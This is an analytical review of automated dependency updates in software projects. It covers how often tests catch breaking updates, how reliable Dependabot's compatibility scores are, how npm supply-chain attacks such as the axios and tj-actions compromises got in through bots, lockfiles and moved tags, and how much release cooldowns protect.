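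Many projects have less testing than those in the study above. Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan (2024), in *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management*, collected 579,206 Dependabot pull requests from 2017 to 2021 and found that only 38 percent had any automatic checks. Of the checks they could classify, 11.2 percent were unrelated to compatibility, such as a job that adds a label to the pull request. When that job succeeds, it shows the same green status as a test, so a merge rule may count it as a pass.

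These measurements are at least five years old, and language models have since made tests much easier to write. *BreakGuard* (2026) uses language models to write tests meant to detect breaking updates. Projects with many such tests might catch more breaking updates than projects did in 2021, but Chen and colleagues still list detecting behavioural breaks at scale as an open problem.

### Failures that the update didn't cause

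Tests also fail when the update is fine. According to He and colleagues, Rombaut and other researchers studied the Greenkeeper bot and found that its warnings about breaking updates created a lot of work, and that many were false alarms caused by problems in the project's own CI. Tanaka and colleagues summarise the same study as showing that a large share of Greenkeeper's notifications took maintainers' attention without a matching benefit.

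In Venturini and colleagues' npm data, dependencies caused only 35 percent of the 1,276 failed test runs. Errors in the package itself caused slightly more, and about a fifth came from outside services or packages that no longer existed. The researchers were running old code years later, so a live project should see fewer failures of those kinds.

A false alarm does little direct harm under auto-merge, because the update waits for a person. The danger is that people get used to ignoring failures. Rombaut and colleagues found that developers merged 28 percent of the Dependabot pull requests whose checks had failed. The researchers suggest that developers knew the failures were unrelated to the update, which is plausible, but the figures don't show how often the developers were right.

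### Borrowing other projects' test results

Dependabot's compatibility score is based on the idea that the tests of many projects might make up for weak tests in one. When Dependabot proposes moving datefmt from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3 in a project whose tests were already passing, it records whether they still pass. The score is the percentage of these runs that passed, whether or not the projects merged the update. Dependabot shows the score as a badge on the pull request once it has at least five runs. Until then, the badge reads "unknown".

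The badge nearly always shows "unknown". He and colleagues found a known score on only 3.4 percent of pull requests. Even among 20 very popular npm packages, 98.5 percent of the version pairs they sampled had no score. Rombaut and colleagues, using Dependabot's own records, found that 83 percent of the version pairs with at least one run had fewer than five. One reason is that the score treats each pair of versions separately, so a project moving from 1.4.1 to 1.4.3 adds nothing to the score for 1.4.2 to 1.4.3. But He and colleagues also found scores missing for pairs with plenty of test results, and Dependabot's maintainers declined to explain why, saying the details were confidential.

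Where a score exists, it is usually high and often based on little data. In Dependabot's records, 76 percent of the scores with enough runs were above 90 percent. If an update broke the tests of 45 percent of projects, five projects would still all pass about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), and the badge would show 100 percent. Rombaut and colleagues calculated the margin of error for each score with at least five runs, and for half of them it extended more than 15 percentage points from the score. They recommend showing the margin beside the score.

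More runs would reduce the effect of chance on the score, but they wouldn't make up for weak tests. If few projects test the behaviour that changed, a thousand can pass even though the update breaks a project that depends on that behaviour. Averaging can also hide a useful warning, since a single failure among 40 runs might come from the only project that uses the package in the same way as the one considering the update.

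Rombaut and colleagues suggest pooling runs from a range of starting versions. Counting every update to 1.4.3 from any 1.x version gave about five times as many runs in Dependabot's records. They also found that a project's own history with update bots was a better predictor than the compatibility score of which updates it would merge. But developers can merge an update that later breaks something, so predicting merges is not the same as predicting which updates are safe.

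Renovate has a comparable feature called Merge Confidence, which rates updates as low, neutral, high or very high. Mend's *Renovate Smart Merge Control Implementation Examples* gives a rule that groups all minor and patch updates rated high or very high into one pull request and merges it automatically. Other rules hold back low and neutral updates until a person approves them. Mend describes the updates that pass as "known to be trusted". The guide doesn't explain how Mend assigns the ratings or how often highly rated updates break something, so teams can't use it to estimate the risk of adopting the rule.

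### How many breakages get through?

A simple formula combines these figures:

```
escaped breakages = updates × share that break the project × (1 − share the tests catch)
```

The median project studied by He and colleagues had received 204 Dependabot pull requests, so a busy project might take in 200 minor and patch updates a year. A reasonable guess is that 2 percent of these break the project, which matches the rate of new breaks per release in the npm study. That rate could be too high because one release could contain several updates, or too low because the tests missed some breaks. At 2 percent, four updates a year would break the project. If the tests catch 47 percent of them, about 2.1 reach the main code (200 × 0.02 × 0.53).

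The result changes with the quality of the tests and the assumed rate of breakage:

| Share of breaks the tests catch | 1% of updates break | 2% break | 5% break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the best quarter of projects, direct dependencies) | 0.4 a year | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 47% (the average for code the tests run) | 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 26% (the rough estimate for all direct calls) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 0% (no useful tests) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

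Going from average tests to those in the best quarter cuts the number of escapes by more than half. But even with no useful tests, 98 percent of the updates in the middle column would be harmless, compared with about 99 percent of those merged with average tests. A developer who sees hundreds of updates pass their tests and merge without trouble may credit the tests, even though most of those updates would have been harmless anyway.

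The same figures show why so few teams read every update. Hejderup and Gousios needed one to four hours to check each of their pull requests properly. At that rate, checking 200 updates a year would take 200 to 800 hours, or roughly 100 to 400 hours for each break avoided, even if the reader caught every break the tests missed. The project's own developers would work faster than researchers new to the code, and they could read only the updates to packages where a mistake would do serious damage. For an ordinary development tool, reverting the occasional bad update is clearly less work.

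The formula counts every break equally, whether it misaligns a date on a page that nobody visits or charges customers the wrong amount. The studies also don't measure how long a silent break lasts before someone notices it, which can matter more than how many there are.

### Accidents on record

The best-documented accidents in these studies happened when npm installed a new version that a project's version range allowed, not through auto-merge. When socket.io 1.4.0 broke karma, karma's maintainers published a fix within a day, but people had downloaded karma about 146,000 times in the meantime. Release 3.4 of escope, a package for analysing JavaScript code, broke babel-eslint, which depended on it indirectly. That breakage also lasted a day, with about 80,000 downloads.

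A lockfile and a bot that merged only when CI passed would probably have stopped both updates. Karma runs tests and babel-eslint helps check code, so CI usually fails when either breaks. The accidents became well known because they were obvious and affected many people at once, which also makes them the easiest kind for tests to catch.

Less obvious breaks can come from combinations of changes that nobody thought to test. Venturini and colleagues describe a bug fix in broccoli-plugin, a package used to build websites, that clashed with a change made to another package almost three years earlier. Each change had worked well enough on its own. A release of the other package resolved the conflict after fifteen days. Across the study's cases, package authors who fixed a break took a median of seven days. When they didn't fix it, or the affected project acted first, recovery took about 134 days.

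Will Larson reports that his rule merged a faulty update because a test was missing, which is closer to the kind of failure that auto-merge risks. First-hand reports like his can show how a failure happens, but counting them would not give a failure rate. A team that reverts a bad update in ten minutes has little reason to write about it, and a company with private code may never publish anything. A report may also blame the faulty package without mentioning that a rule merged it.

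Downgrades leave a more complete trace, because a project's history records them whether or not anyone writes a postmortem. Cogo, Oliva and Hassan (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Dependency Downgrades in the npm Ecosystem*, treat a downgrade as a sign that the newer version didn't suit the project at the time. In the Greenkeeper projects that Mirhosseini and Parnin studied, there was about one downgrade for every six upgrades. That is far above the 2 percent assumed in the example, but developers may also downgrade as a precaution, and one bad release can lead to several downgrades. The count also doesn't separate updates merged by a rule from those merged by a person, so it can't show whether auto-merge made breakage more common.

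## How did malicious releases get in through automated updates?

The breakages described so far were accidents. In a supply-chain attack, someone deliberately puts harmful code into a package to reach the people who install it. In most npm attacks since 2025, the attacker stole a maintainer's account or access token and published a new release under the package's real name. The attacker then chooses the version number, and a project's tests will normally still pass because the package still works as before.

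Much of this malware was in the scripts that packages can run during installation. Such a script has the same access as whoever started the installation, so it can read passwords and access keys on a test server or a developer's laptop. It can do damage before the package's ordinary code runs.

### Four routes into a project

If datefmt 1.4.3, the small update in the web shop example, were malicious, it could reach the shop in four ways, two of which need no update bot. Reports on real attacks, however, often attribute every infection to automated updates.

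A project may run the malware while testing the bot's pull request. CI has to install the new version to test it, so the install script runs before any person or rule merges the change. Renovate turns off install scripts on its own machine, but a project's test server normally runs them. ReversingLabs, a software security company, points out that GitHub's own test machines start fresh for every run, so malware can't persist there, while a company's own build machine may stay infected. Even on a fresh machine, the script can send out any keys the test job can access.

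If the shop uses auto-merge, the update is merged once the tests pass, and the lockfile then lists 1.4.3. Every later build, and every developer who installs the project's packages, gets the malicious release until someone changes the lockfile or npm removes the release. Builds of the main code also tend to have access to more valuable keys than tests of a proposed update, such as the keys for publishing the finished software.

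A loose version range can bring in a malicious release without a bot or a pull request. If the range is "1.4.2 or any later 1.x version", for example, npm installs the newest version that fits when the project has no lockfile or a developer runs `npm update`.

The last route, a moved tag, mainly affects GitHub Actions components. If an attacker points a tag such as "v4" at different code, the shop's next automated job will run that code, even though no file in the shop's repository has changed.

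The main attacks since 2025 took these routes, as far as the public evidence goes:

| Attack | Routes with evidence | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| tj-actions/changed-files, March 2025 | Moved tag; auto-merge in some projects that used it | Whether auto-merge also helped the bad code into tj-actions itself |
| eslint-config-prettier, July 2025 | Pull-request check and auto-merge at one company | How most of the 46 known lockfiles came to list it |
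| chalk and debug, September 2025 | None documented by a victim | Which routes mattered |
| Shai-Hulud worms, September and November 2025 | Loose range at one company; an install by hand at another | Any part for auto-merge |
| trivy-action, March 2026 | Moved tag, then the bot's pull-request check | How many of the bots' proposals merged automatically |
| axios, March 2026 | Auto-merge in 50 pull requests; installs with no update bot | What started many of the infected test runs |

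### One bot proposed, another approved

The package eslint-config-prettier stops two popular JavaScript tools, a linter and a code formatter, from contradicting each other. It is the kind of development tool that many teams are most willing to update automatically. Its maintainer, JounQin, fell for a phishing email that imitated npm's support address, and the attacker used the stolen access to publish four malicious versions on July 18, 2025. *Supply Chain Security Alert* (Kurmi, 2025) lists them as 8.10.1, 9.1.1, 10.1.6 and 10.1.7. All four were numbered as patch releases, so a rule that merges patch releases would accept them. They covered three major versions, so projects that had stayed on an older one were exposed too.

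The first malicious version appeared at 15:51 GMT and the last was gone by 18:40, according to ReversingLabs. The package had tens of millions of downloads a week. The install script started a trojan that gives an attacker remote control of the machine, but apparently only on Windows. CI jobs often run on Linux, where the script would have done no harm, so probably far more projects installed the package than lost anything.

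ReversingLabs found a clear case of auto-merge at Dott, a company that runs shared bikes. Dependabot opened a pull request for the malicious version, and the checks on that pull request installed it. A second bot then gave the required approval and merged the pull request, which added the malicious version to the lockfile.

By the time ReversingLabs looked, the same automation had already replaced the malicious version at Dott with a clean one published three days later. A project that had merged the bad version by hand and updated only every few months might have kept it in its lockfile much longer. But replacing a package doesn't undo anything its install script did, so a team still has to change any passwords and keys the script could have reached.

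ReversingLabs also searched GitHub for the checksum of version 10.1.7 and found it in 46 lockfiles, including one in netperf, a Microsoft project. Lockfiles don't record how a version was added, so this count doesn't show how many projects auto-merged it. A developer may have run an update command or merged a bot's pull request by hand. ReversingLabs attributed the change to automated updating in several repositories but didn't say how many. Kurmi likewise reports that "multiple repositories" merged pull requests from Dependabot and Renovate, but doesn't separate merges made by people from automatic ones.

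The figure could also undercount affected projects. The search covered only one of the four malicious versions, and only public code. It would probably miss projects that had already removed the malicious version, as Dott had, and those whose checks ran the package in a pull request that was never merged.

ReversingLabs calls automated upgrades "the main reason" the attack probably had a significant impact on other organisations. Dott's case shows how that could happen, but the count doesn't show that automated upgrades were the main route. More than 14,000 npm packages listed eslint-config-prettier as an ordinary dependency when it should have been a development one. Anyone installing those packages during the three hours could have received the malicious release through a version range, though nobody knows how many did.

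The same phishing campaign reached a package called "is", which had not had a new release in more than six years. A version range will accept a package's first release in six years just as it would any other, so relying on a dormant package may feel safer than it is.

### A moved tag and a disputed merge

In March 2025, an attacker used a stolen access token to add code to tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Actions component that lists which files a pull request changes. More than 23,000 repositories used the component. The added code copied the credentials in a test machine's memory into the job's log. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists access keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and private encryption keys among the secrets exposed.

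The attacker then pointed most of the component's existing version tags, from v1.0.0 to v44.5.1 and beyond, to one malicious commit, according to StepSecurity, the company that discovered the attack. Even a project that had deliberately stayed on a years-old version got the new code the next time its jobs ran. Most users therefore received it without any involvement from an update bot or a merge rule.

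Accounts differ on whether auto-merge helped the malicious commit get into tj-actions. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says it did. According to the report, the attacker made the commit look like Renovate's work and added it to a pull request that the real Renovate bot had opened. The project's settings then merged the pull request automatically.

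A commenter who identified himself as Renovate's author gave a different account in a Hacker News discussion, *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*. He believed the commit was an orphan, meaning it was in the repository but not on any branch. He wrote that the attacker used the false name to make the commit less noticeable, not to trick anyone into accepting a pull request. He was writing partly from memory because the repository was offline by then.

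Unit 42's version is technically possible. GitHub cancels auto-merge when someone without write access pushes to the branch, but this attacker had write access. But the attacker didn't need a merge, because a tag can also point to an orphan commit. Unit 42 itself found orphan commits elsewhere in the same campaign, including one in tj-actions aimed at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The public evidence doesn't settle which method the attacker used. Even if Unit 42 is right, auto-merge only helped the attacker disguise the change, since the stolen token already allowed changes to the code. More generally, attackers have sometimes passed the checks that projects use to recognise trusted bots.

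Some projects had pinned tj-actions to a digest, which protects against moved tags. But once the tags pointed to the malicious commit, Renovate treated the pinned digest like any outdated component and proposed updating it to the new commit. Renovate's author acknowledged that some users had auto-merge switched on for such updates, but said this isn't the default. Another commenter pointed to maven-lockfile, a tool for pinning Java dependencies, which appeared to have auto-merged the malicious commit into its own code.

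The same thing happened a year later with trivy-action, a component that scans code for vulnerabilities. *Supply chain attacks every other morning*, from GitGuardian, a company that specialises in leaked credentials, describes cases where Renovate opened pull requests that replaced a pinned commit with a malicious one while the version label stayed the same. Most of these pull requests edited the file that defines an automated job, and the edit triggered the job, so the malicious code ran within the pull request that introduced it.

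The usual advice ranks digest pins among the safest updates, which is right when a dependency is first pinned. But if the digest later changes while the version label stays the same, someone has moved the tag to different code, and may have done so maliciously. A merge rule that treats both updates as safe because the version hasn't changed will let through the kind of change that pinning is supposed to stop.

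How much the malware could steal from a pull request depended on the project's settings. GitGuardian says that a job started by an ordinary pull request gets no secrets and can only read the repository, while a job started by a different trigger, pull_request_target, gets full access to both. On Hacker News, one participant made the same point about secrets, and another replied that Renovate counts as a trusted contributor wherever a project has installed it. A project may therefore give a bot's pull request more access than a stranger's.

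### Attacks where auto-merge doesn't appear

In September 2025, an attacker phished another npm maintainer and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* notes that the malicious versions stayed up for roughly two hours, more than enough time for an update bot to find one and open a pull request.

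Unlike the others, this malware changed cryptocurrency wallet addresses inside web pages so that payments would go to the attacker, and it ran only when a visitor's browser loaded the code. Testing it in a pull request would have done little harm, since a test server has no wallet. To cause harm, the bad version had to be built into a website and published within about two hours, or before somebody noticed. That could happen in a project that used auto-merge and automatic deployment, or in one that installed the newest allowed versions each time it built the site. But no company appears to have published an account of either happening, so GitHub's point remains hypothetical.

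The Shai-Hulud worms of September and November 2025 spread by themselves. When an infected package ran on a machine with an npm publishing token, the worm added itself to other packages the token could publish and released new versions of them. Datadog Security Labs estimated that the November wave took data from more than 500 GitHub users in over 150 organisations, and called this a lower bound. Anything that installs new releases quickly helps this kind of worm spread, but the two most detailed accounts from victims of the November wave involve no update bot.

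Postman, which makes tools for testing programming interfaces, traced its infection to an automated build. According to Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*, the build started at 9 p.m. Pacific time on November 23, about five hours after the worm had reached a set of packages called AsyncAPI. The repository had no proper lockfile, so npm installed the newest versions. The build also held a token that could publish Postman's own packages, and over the next fifteen minutes the worm used it to release three infected versions of each of 17 packages. Nobody was watching the build, but the worm got in through a loose version range, and a lockfile would have kept it out of that build.

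About 16 hours after the malicious versions appeared, an engineer at Trigger.dev, which makes software for running background jobs, was trying out a new project on a laptop and ran a command that installed its packages. The company never found out which package was responsible, partly because the engineer may have deleted the project. The attacker had access to the engineer's GitHub account for about 17 hours before doing anything visible, then overwrote 199 branches in ten minutes. Turning off auto-merge would have made no difference to either company.

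### Three hours of axios

Axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to send requests over the web, has more than 100 million downloads a week. On March 31, 2026, an attacker used its lead maintainer's npm account to publish versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. Both added a dependency, plain-crypto-js, whose install script put a remote-control trojan on Windows, macOS and Linux machines. The first was published at 00:21 UTC, and npm removed both about three hours later.

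This attack has produced the best figures on update bots so far. GitGuardian saw the first public repository upgrade to the malicious version five minutes after its release, in a commit by Dependabot. It found at least 895 public repositories that upgraded during the attack. Of the 527 upgrades it could still examine, 313 went directly to a branch and 214 came through pull requests. Bots opened 154 of the pull requests, including 111 by Dependabot and 30 by Renovate. Projects merged 95 of those 154, 50 of them through a bot account.

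Auto-merge certainly let in a malicious release dozens of times, but the 50 merges are less than a tenth of the upgrades GitGuardian could examine. The 313 direct changes might include more such cases, since Renovate's branch mode pushes updates without a pull request. They might also be mostly developers updating by hand or bots preparing a proposal, and GitGuardian doesn't break them down.

Accounts that were not bots merged the other 45 pull requests. Most were presumably people who clicked "merge" without catching the malicious version, although a script that uses a person's access token also appears under that person's name. GitGuardian concludes that the malicious version spread "without a single human approval", which fits the 50 that bots merged but probably not many of the 45.

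The rule made a difference by speeding up merges. Bots made just over half of these merges, compared with roughly one in nine in the pull requests that He and colleagues collected up to 2022. Auto-merge may have become more common since then, but bots are also more likely to merge a malicious release that lasts only three hours, because they act faster than people. At half past midnight UTC, most European developers were asleep. If a project left its pull requests until the morning, the release would have been gone.

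GitGuardian's example of a fast merge is JHipster, a tool that generates web applications. Its workflow, much like the samples GitHub publishes, turned on auto-merge for every Dependabot update except major ones. Dependabot's upgrade began 40 minutes after the malicious release, and the workflow merged it 16 minutes later.

JHipster was already infected by then. GitHub sent the project a warning, which Dubois (2026) forwarded to its mailing list as *Important Information about your GitHub Account*. The warning lists automated jobs that installed the malicious axios and exchanged data with the attacker's server. The first job listed for JHipster's main repository dates from 00:27:54 UTC, about half an hour before the upgrade that GitGuardian describes and about 48 minutes before its merge, so something else must have started it. It could have been another pull request, or a test that installs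 the newest version allowed by a version range. A job in a separate repository, jhipster-daily-builds, was probably a scheduled build.

In all, GitHub listed 13 jobs in five JHipster repositories. Auto-merge may have caused some of the later ones, but switching it off would not have prevented the earliest. Dubois replaced the secret for Docker Hub, where the project publishes ready-to-run software, and found no sign of misuse in its logs. The maintainers didn't know who owned an npm token that two of the repositories had used, so he removed most people's permission to publish on npm until they could find out.

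Other reports are mixed. On the morning of the attack, Straßberger (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack [v1.14.1] [0.30.4]*, named Authelia, an open source login system, as a project whose automatic updates "may have executed" the malware in CI. He guessed that there were other such projects, but his report was an early warning rather than a finding. In *The Axios npm supply chain incident* (2026), NVISO, a security firm that monitors its customers' computers, reports infections mainly on developers' workstations and in Docker containers, which are packaged environments for running software. Update bots don't normally work in either place, but a developer's machine can pick up a bad version from a lockfile that a bot has changed.

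OpenAI was among the victims. A job that helps sign its Mac apps, so that users can tell they are genuine, downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes this to a component referred to by a changeable tag and the lack of a minimum age for new packages. It mentions neither an update bot nor auto-merge. Unlike in the tj-actions attack, the attacker hadn't moved a tag, so the job most likely fetched the newest axios available. OpenAI thought the signing certificate had probably not leaked but replaced it anyway, so all its Mac users had to update their apps.

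By contrast, *Axios NPM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), by the software company WSO2, reports that the company's official releases followed their lockfiles and never picked up the malicious versions. Customers were at risk only if they had changed the official set-up, by installing from a loose version range or by running npm's update command during those three hours. Lockfiles protect against this route unless a bot or a person writes the malicious version into them.

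### Would a reviewer have caught them?

A reviewer who read only the pull request would probably have missed most of these releases, but one who also knew to check the published package would have had a good chance of catching several.

For eslint-config-prettier, the pull request showed a new patch number and a new checksum. It may also have shown one extra line that a very attentive reader could have questioned, because npm's lockfile format flags packages that run a script during installation. There were stronger clues outside the pull request. According to SafeDep's *eslint-config-prettier Compromised*, a GitHub user named dasa reported seemingly unplanned versions of the package on npm on the day of the attack. Four of them had no matching commits or pull requests in the project's repository, according to Gooding (2025) in *Active Supply Chain Attack*.

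Renovate runs a web page that compares the published contents of two versions. The change looked plainly wrong there, because a package of formatting settings doesn't need to start a Windows program. The lack of matching commits was a less reliable clue, because Kurmi also found none for versions 10.1.8 and 10.1.9, which are not on the list of malicious versions.

Reviewers could have seen more warning signs in the axios pull request. Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* compared 1.14.1 with the version before it and found that all 85 source files were identical. The only change was one line that added plain-crypto-js. A new package normally gets its own entry in the lockfile, so the pull request would have been longer than a typical patch update and contained an unfamiliar name. A reviewer who looked up that name would have found that the attacker had published the package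 on npm less than a day earlier. But "plain-crypto-js" sounds like an ordinary encryption library, and reviewers are used to skimming lockfiles.

The malicious versions also had no release on axios's GitHub page, which Willison (2026) suggests as a useful warning sign in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*. In a Dependabot pull request, the missing release would show up as missing release notes. That is a weak signal by itself, since He and colleagues found no release notes in nearly a quarter of the bot's pull requests. Asking the project might not have helped at first either, because the attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and deleted the first warnings posted there, according to Datadog Security Labs.

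The 45 merges by non-bot accounts suggest how such a review usually goes, but they don't show how many people looked at the proposal and rejected it. Another 59 of the bots' pull requests were never merged, perhaps because somebody noticed the malicious release, the tests failed, or nobody got to them in time.

Most users of tj-actions had nothing to review, because the moved tag left their own code unchanged. Projects that pinned the component did get a pull request, which replaced one long string of letters and digits with another. Anyone who followed the link to the new commit could have found a block of encoded text and a label showing that GitHub could not verify the author. The label was a clue that the commit did not come from the real Renovate bot, which signs its commits. But Renovate's author admits that "most people don't look at that".

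A version update doesn't show the code in the published package, so a reviewer would not have seen the code for handling wallet addresses in Chalk. Anyone who had seen it would surely have stopped, because Chalk adds colour to text in a terminal. A version update also doesn't show the two files and install script that Shai-Hulud added to each package it infected. At Postman and Trigger.dev, there was no pull request to read anyway.

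Reading the whole change isn't always enough to catch malicious code. ReversingLabs describes a 2025 pull request to an extension for the code editor VS Code, sent from a newly created account. It contained more than 4,000 lines of useful code and two lines that added a malicious dependency, and the project merged it. A suspicious line would be easier to notice in a bot's update, which has less code around it.

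CI usually starts as soon as the bot opens the pull request, so by the time a person reviews it, a malicious install script has already run with whatever access the checks allow. Refusing the merge still keeps the malware out of later builds and off colleagues' machines. To protect the keys in its test jobs, however, a team has to approve the update before the tests start or keep the keys out of those jobs.

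On the other hand, a reviewer who was slow to merge an update would often have been safe without reading it. The malicious versions of eslint-config-prettier, chalk and axios were removed within about three hours, and the median Dependabot pull request in the study by He and colleagues took a little over four hours to merge.

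## How much protection comes from waiting before taking a new release?

A cooldown makes that slowness deliberate. The update bot or package manager ignores each release until it has been public for a set time, often three or seven days. If datefmt 1.4.3 came out on a Monday morning, a three-day cooldown would keep the web shop's bot from proposing the update before Thursday. If the release were malicious, npm would most likely have removed it by then.

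Waiting helps only because somebody else examines the release in the meantime. Security companies scan new packages as they appear on npm. One of them, Socket, flagged the malicious axios release about six minutes after publication, according to *Patch fast let it bake*. npm still took about three hours to remove it. Users find other malicious releases when they notice something odd, as happened with eslint-config-prettier.

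A cooldown protects most if it delays the pull request as well as the merge, because a malicious install script can run as soon as CI tests the pull request. Dependabot waits before it opens the pull request. By default, Renovate doesn't even create the branch until the cooldown ends, according to Renovate's *Minimum Release Age*.

### From vanishing packages to stolen accounts

Renovate first added a delay to protect projects from withdrawn releases. npm lets authors withdraw a release during its first 72 hours, and a project that has already moved to that version can no longer install it. Arkins's *unpublish-safe status check* (2017) gave Renovate a check that stayed pending until every update on a branch was at least 24 hours old. Tanaka and colleagues date a more general option, stabilityDays, to 2019 and give the same reason for it. Renovate's maintainers have since renamed it minimumReleaseAge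 and now describe it as a defence against supply-chain attacks.

GitHub added a cooldown option to Dependabot on July 1, 2025. Its announcement, *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025), recommended the option to teams that wanted fewer pull requests or more conservative updates, and did not mention malicious releases. Attitudes changed within months. The package managers pnpm and Yarn added a minimum age in September 2025, the month of the chalk attack and the first Shai-Hulud worm, and others soon followed. In *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, Nesbitt (2026) could not think of another feature that competing tools had adopted so quickly.

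At first, developers had to turn the delay on, but several tools made it the default during 2026. Dependabot did so on July 14 (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). It now waits three days after a release before proposing an ordinary version update, unless a team sets a different delay or opts out. It still proposes security updates immediately.

| Tool | Setting | Available since | Default wait |
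|---|---|---|---|
| Renovate | minimumReleaseAge | 2019, as stabilityDays | Three days for npm packages in its "best practices" preset |
| Dependabot | cooldown, in days | July 2025 | Three days, since July 2026 |
| pnpm | minimumReleaseAge, in minutes | September 2025 | One day, since version 11 |
| Yarn | npmMinimalAgeGate | September 2025 | One day for new projects, since May 2026 |
| Bun | minimumReleaseAge, in seconds | October 2025 | No default announced |
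| uv (Python) | exclude-newer | December 2025, for relative times such as "1 week" | No default announced |
| npm | min-release-age, in days | February 2026 | None |

pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* justifies a one-day wait by saying that people usually detect malware quickly, so 24 hours will "most likely" be enough. The code editor VS Code waits two hours before updating extensions automatically, while Snyk waits 21 days before proposing an upgrade and doesn't let users change that. *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Cargo, Rust's package manager, will get an optional cooldown in that release.

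Cooldown settings differ between tools, which makes them easy to get wrong. A developer who sets minimumReleaseAge to 7, intending seven days, gets seven minutes in pnpm and seven seconds in Bun. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had written "default: 4" where Dependabot expected "default-days: 4", so its cooldown delayed nothing. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, mentions a postmortem of an attack in which an old version of pnpm ignored the setting. These errors are easy to miss because updates keep arriving as usual.

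### The chance of meeting a short-lived release

The malicious versions of eslint-config-prettier were available for 169 minutes, from the first publication to the last removal. A bot that checks for updates once a day at a random time has about a 12 percent chance of checking during that period (169 ÷ 1,440 minutes). If it checks once a week, the chance is about 1.7 percent (169 ÷ 10,080). If it waits until a release is three days old before proposing it, it has no chance of proposing these versions, because they were removed before then.

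The same reasoning works for other attacks:

```
chance = (time the release is up − delay) ÷ time between checks
```

A result below 0 counts as 0 percent, and a result above 1 counts as 100 percent.

| Malicious release is up for | Daily check, no delay | Weekly check, no delay | Daily check, three-day delay | Weekly check, three-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 49 minutes | 12% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
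| 12 hours | 50% | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 days | 100% | 71% | 100% | 29% |

The calculation assumes that the time of the bot's check is unrelated to the time of the attack. Real schedules are less random, and if many bots run at the start of the working day, an attacker can publish just beforehand and reach far more than 12 percent of them. The calculation also assumes that the bot proposes the malicious version whenever it finds it, and that the registry reports the release's true age and removes it permanently. It doesn't cover the separate risk of a developer running an update command.

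A 12 percent chance for each project means that about 117 of every 1,000 projects that check daily would find the release. A project whose dependencies suffered three such attacks would have a 31 percent chance of finding at least one of the releases (1 − 0.883³). Daily checks are common. Tanaka and colleagues cite a finding by He and colleagues that 56.2 percent of the schedules in Dependabot configurations were daily. A bot that runs every hour, as some Renovate installations do, would certainly find a release that stayed up this long.

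Checking for updates less often gives some of the same protection as a cooldown, but a cooldown gives more protection for the same average wait. An ordinary update waits 3.5 days on average with either weekly checks and no delay or daily checks and a three-day delay. The chance of picking up the short-lived release is 1.7 percent with the weekly checks and zero with the three-day delay.

### Which attacks would a delay have stopped?

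GitHub supports its three-day default by citing a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. The number, years and examples match those in a blog post, *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, which tested a seven-day delay. The post estimates how long the malicious code in each incident was up before the registry removed or flagged it. A seven-day delay would have blocked 11 of the 21 incidents, reduced the exposure in two and not helped with the other eight.

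Five of those eight were not malicious package releases. In four of them, attackers got into the build systems of two software companies, SolarWinds and 3CX, took over the domain Polyfill.io, and altered a script on Codecov's servers. The fifth, Log4Shell, was an accidental flaw in a legitimate library. Excluding these five, a seven-day delay would have blocked 11 of 16 incidents.

The other three show that a delay can't stop every attack. The attacker behind XZ Utils, a compression tool, spent two years earning its maintainer's trust before planting a backdoor. A malicious change to the package event-stream went unnoticed for about two months, and the maintainer of node-ipc deliberately added code that wiped files on Russian machines. A cooldown long enough to stop the event-stream attack would also have delayed every ordinary bug fix by two months.

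The result is weaker for the three-day wait that GitHub chose. The malicious Python package torchtriton was available for about five days, and the compromised tj-actions for about three. For Gluestack, a set of interface components, the review gives only "days". Three of the 11 blocked incidents (tj-actions, reviewdog/action-setup and trivy-action) involved GitHub Actions components, where a moved tag can deliver new code without an update for a bot to delay.

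A waiting period may not protect even pinned components, because update bots can treat a new release as older than it is. Renovate's maintainers warn that, for some sources, the bot dates a changed digest from the original release, so an update caused by a moved tag may pass the age check immediately. According to Nesbitt, Dependabot uses the date of the commit behind the tag, so a release published yesterday from a 100-day-old commit passes a seven-day cooldown.

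Not counting the doubtful cases, a three-day delay would have stopped six of the 21: axios, Nx, Ultralytics, Solana web3.js, Ledger Connect Kit and ua-parser-js. In all six, a malicious release of a popular package lasted two days or less, which is the pattern GitHub says the cooldown is for.

*We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Woodruff, 2025) reports a more favourable result from a smaller sample: eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week. But neither sample is random. The incidents in the 21-incident review were chosen as the ones developers were most likely to have heard of, and neither sample can include malicious releases that nobody has noticed.

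There is little evidence from cooldowns in daily use. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a server that blocks one company's computers from downloading npm and Python releases less than seven days old from the public registries. It blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. Those that Jurković looked at were normal releases of popular packages such as vite and rollup. This is to be expected in twelve days without a major attack, since a cooldown blocks every new release and nearly all of them are harmless.

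### Who had chosen a cooldown

Tanaka and colleagues measured how many projects had set a cooldown in Dependabot before it became the default. They started with the 10,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub and kept 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Between July 2025 and the end of April 2026, 135 of these (9.2 percent) adopted a cooldown.

Two of the researchers read the commit message, pull request and linked issues for each adoption. They could identify a motive in 92 cases, and security played a part in 83 of them. In 43 cases, the project was responding to a warning from a security linter such as zizmor, which checks GitHub's automation files for risky settings. Some of those developers may just have wanted to clear the warning rather than protect against malicious releases.

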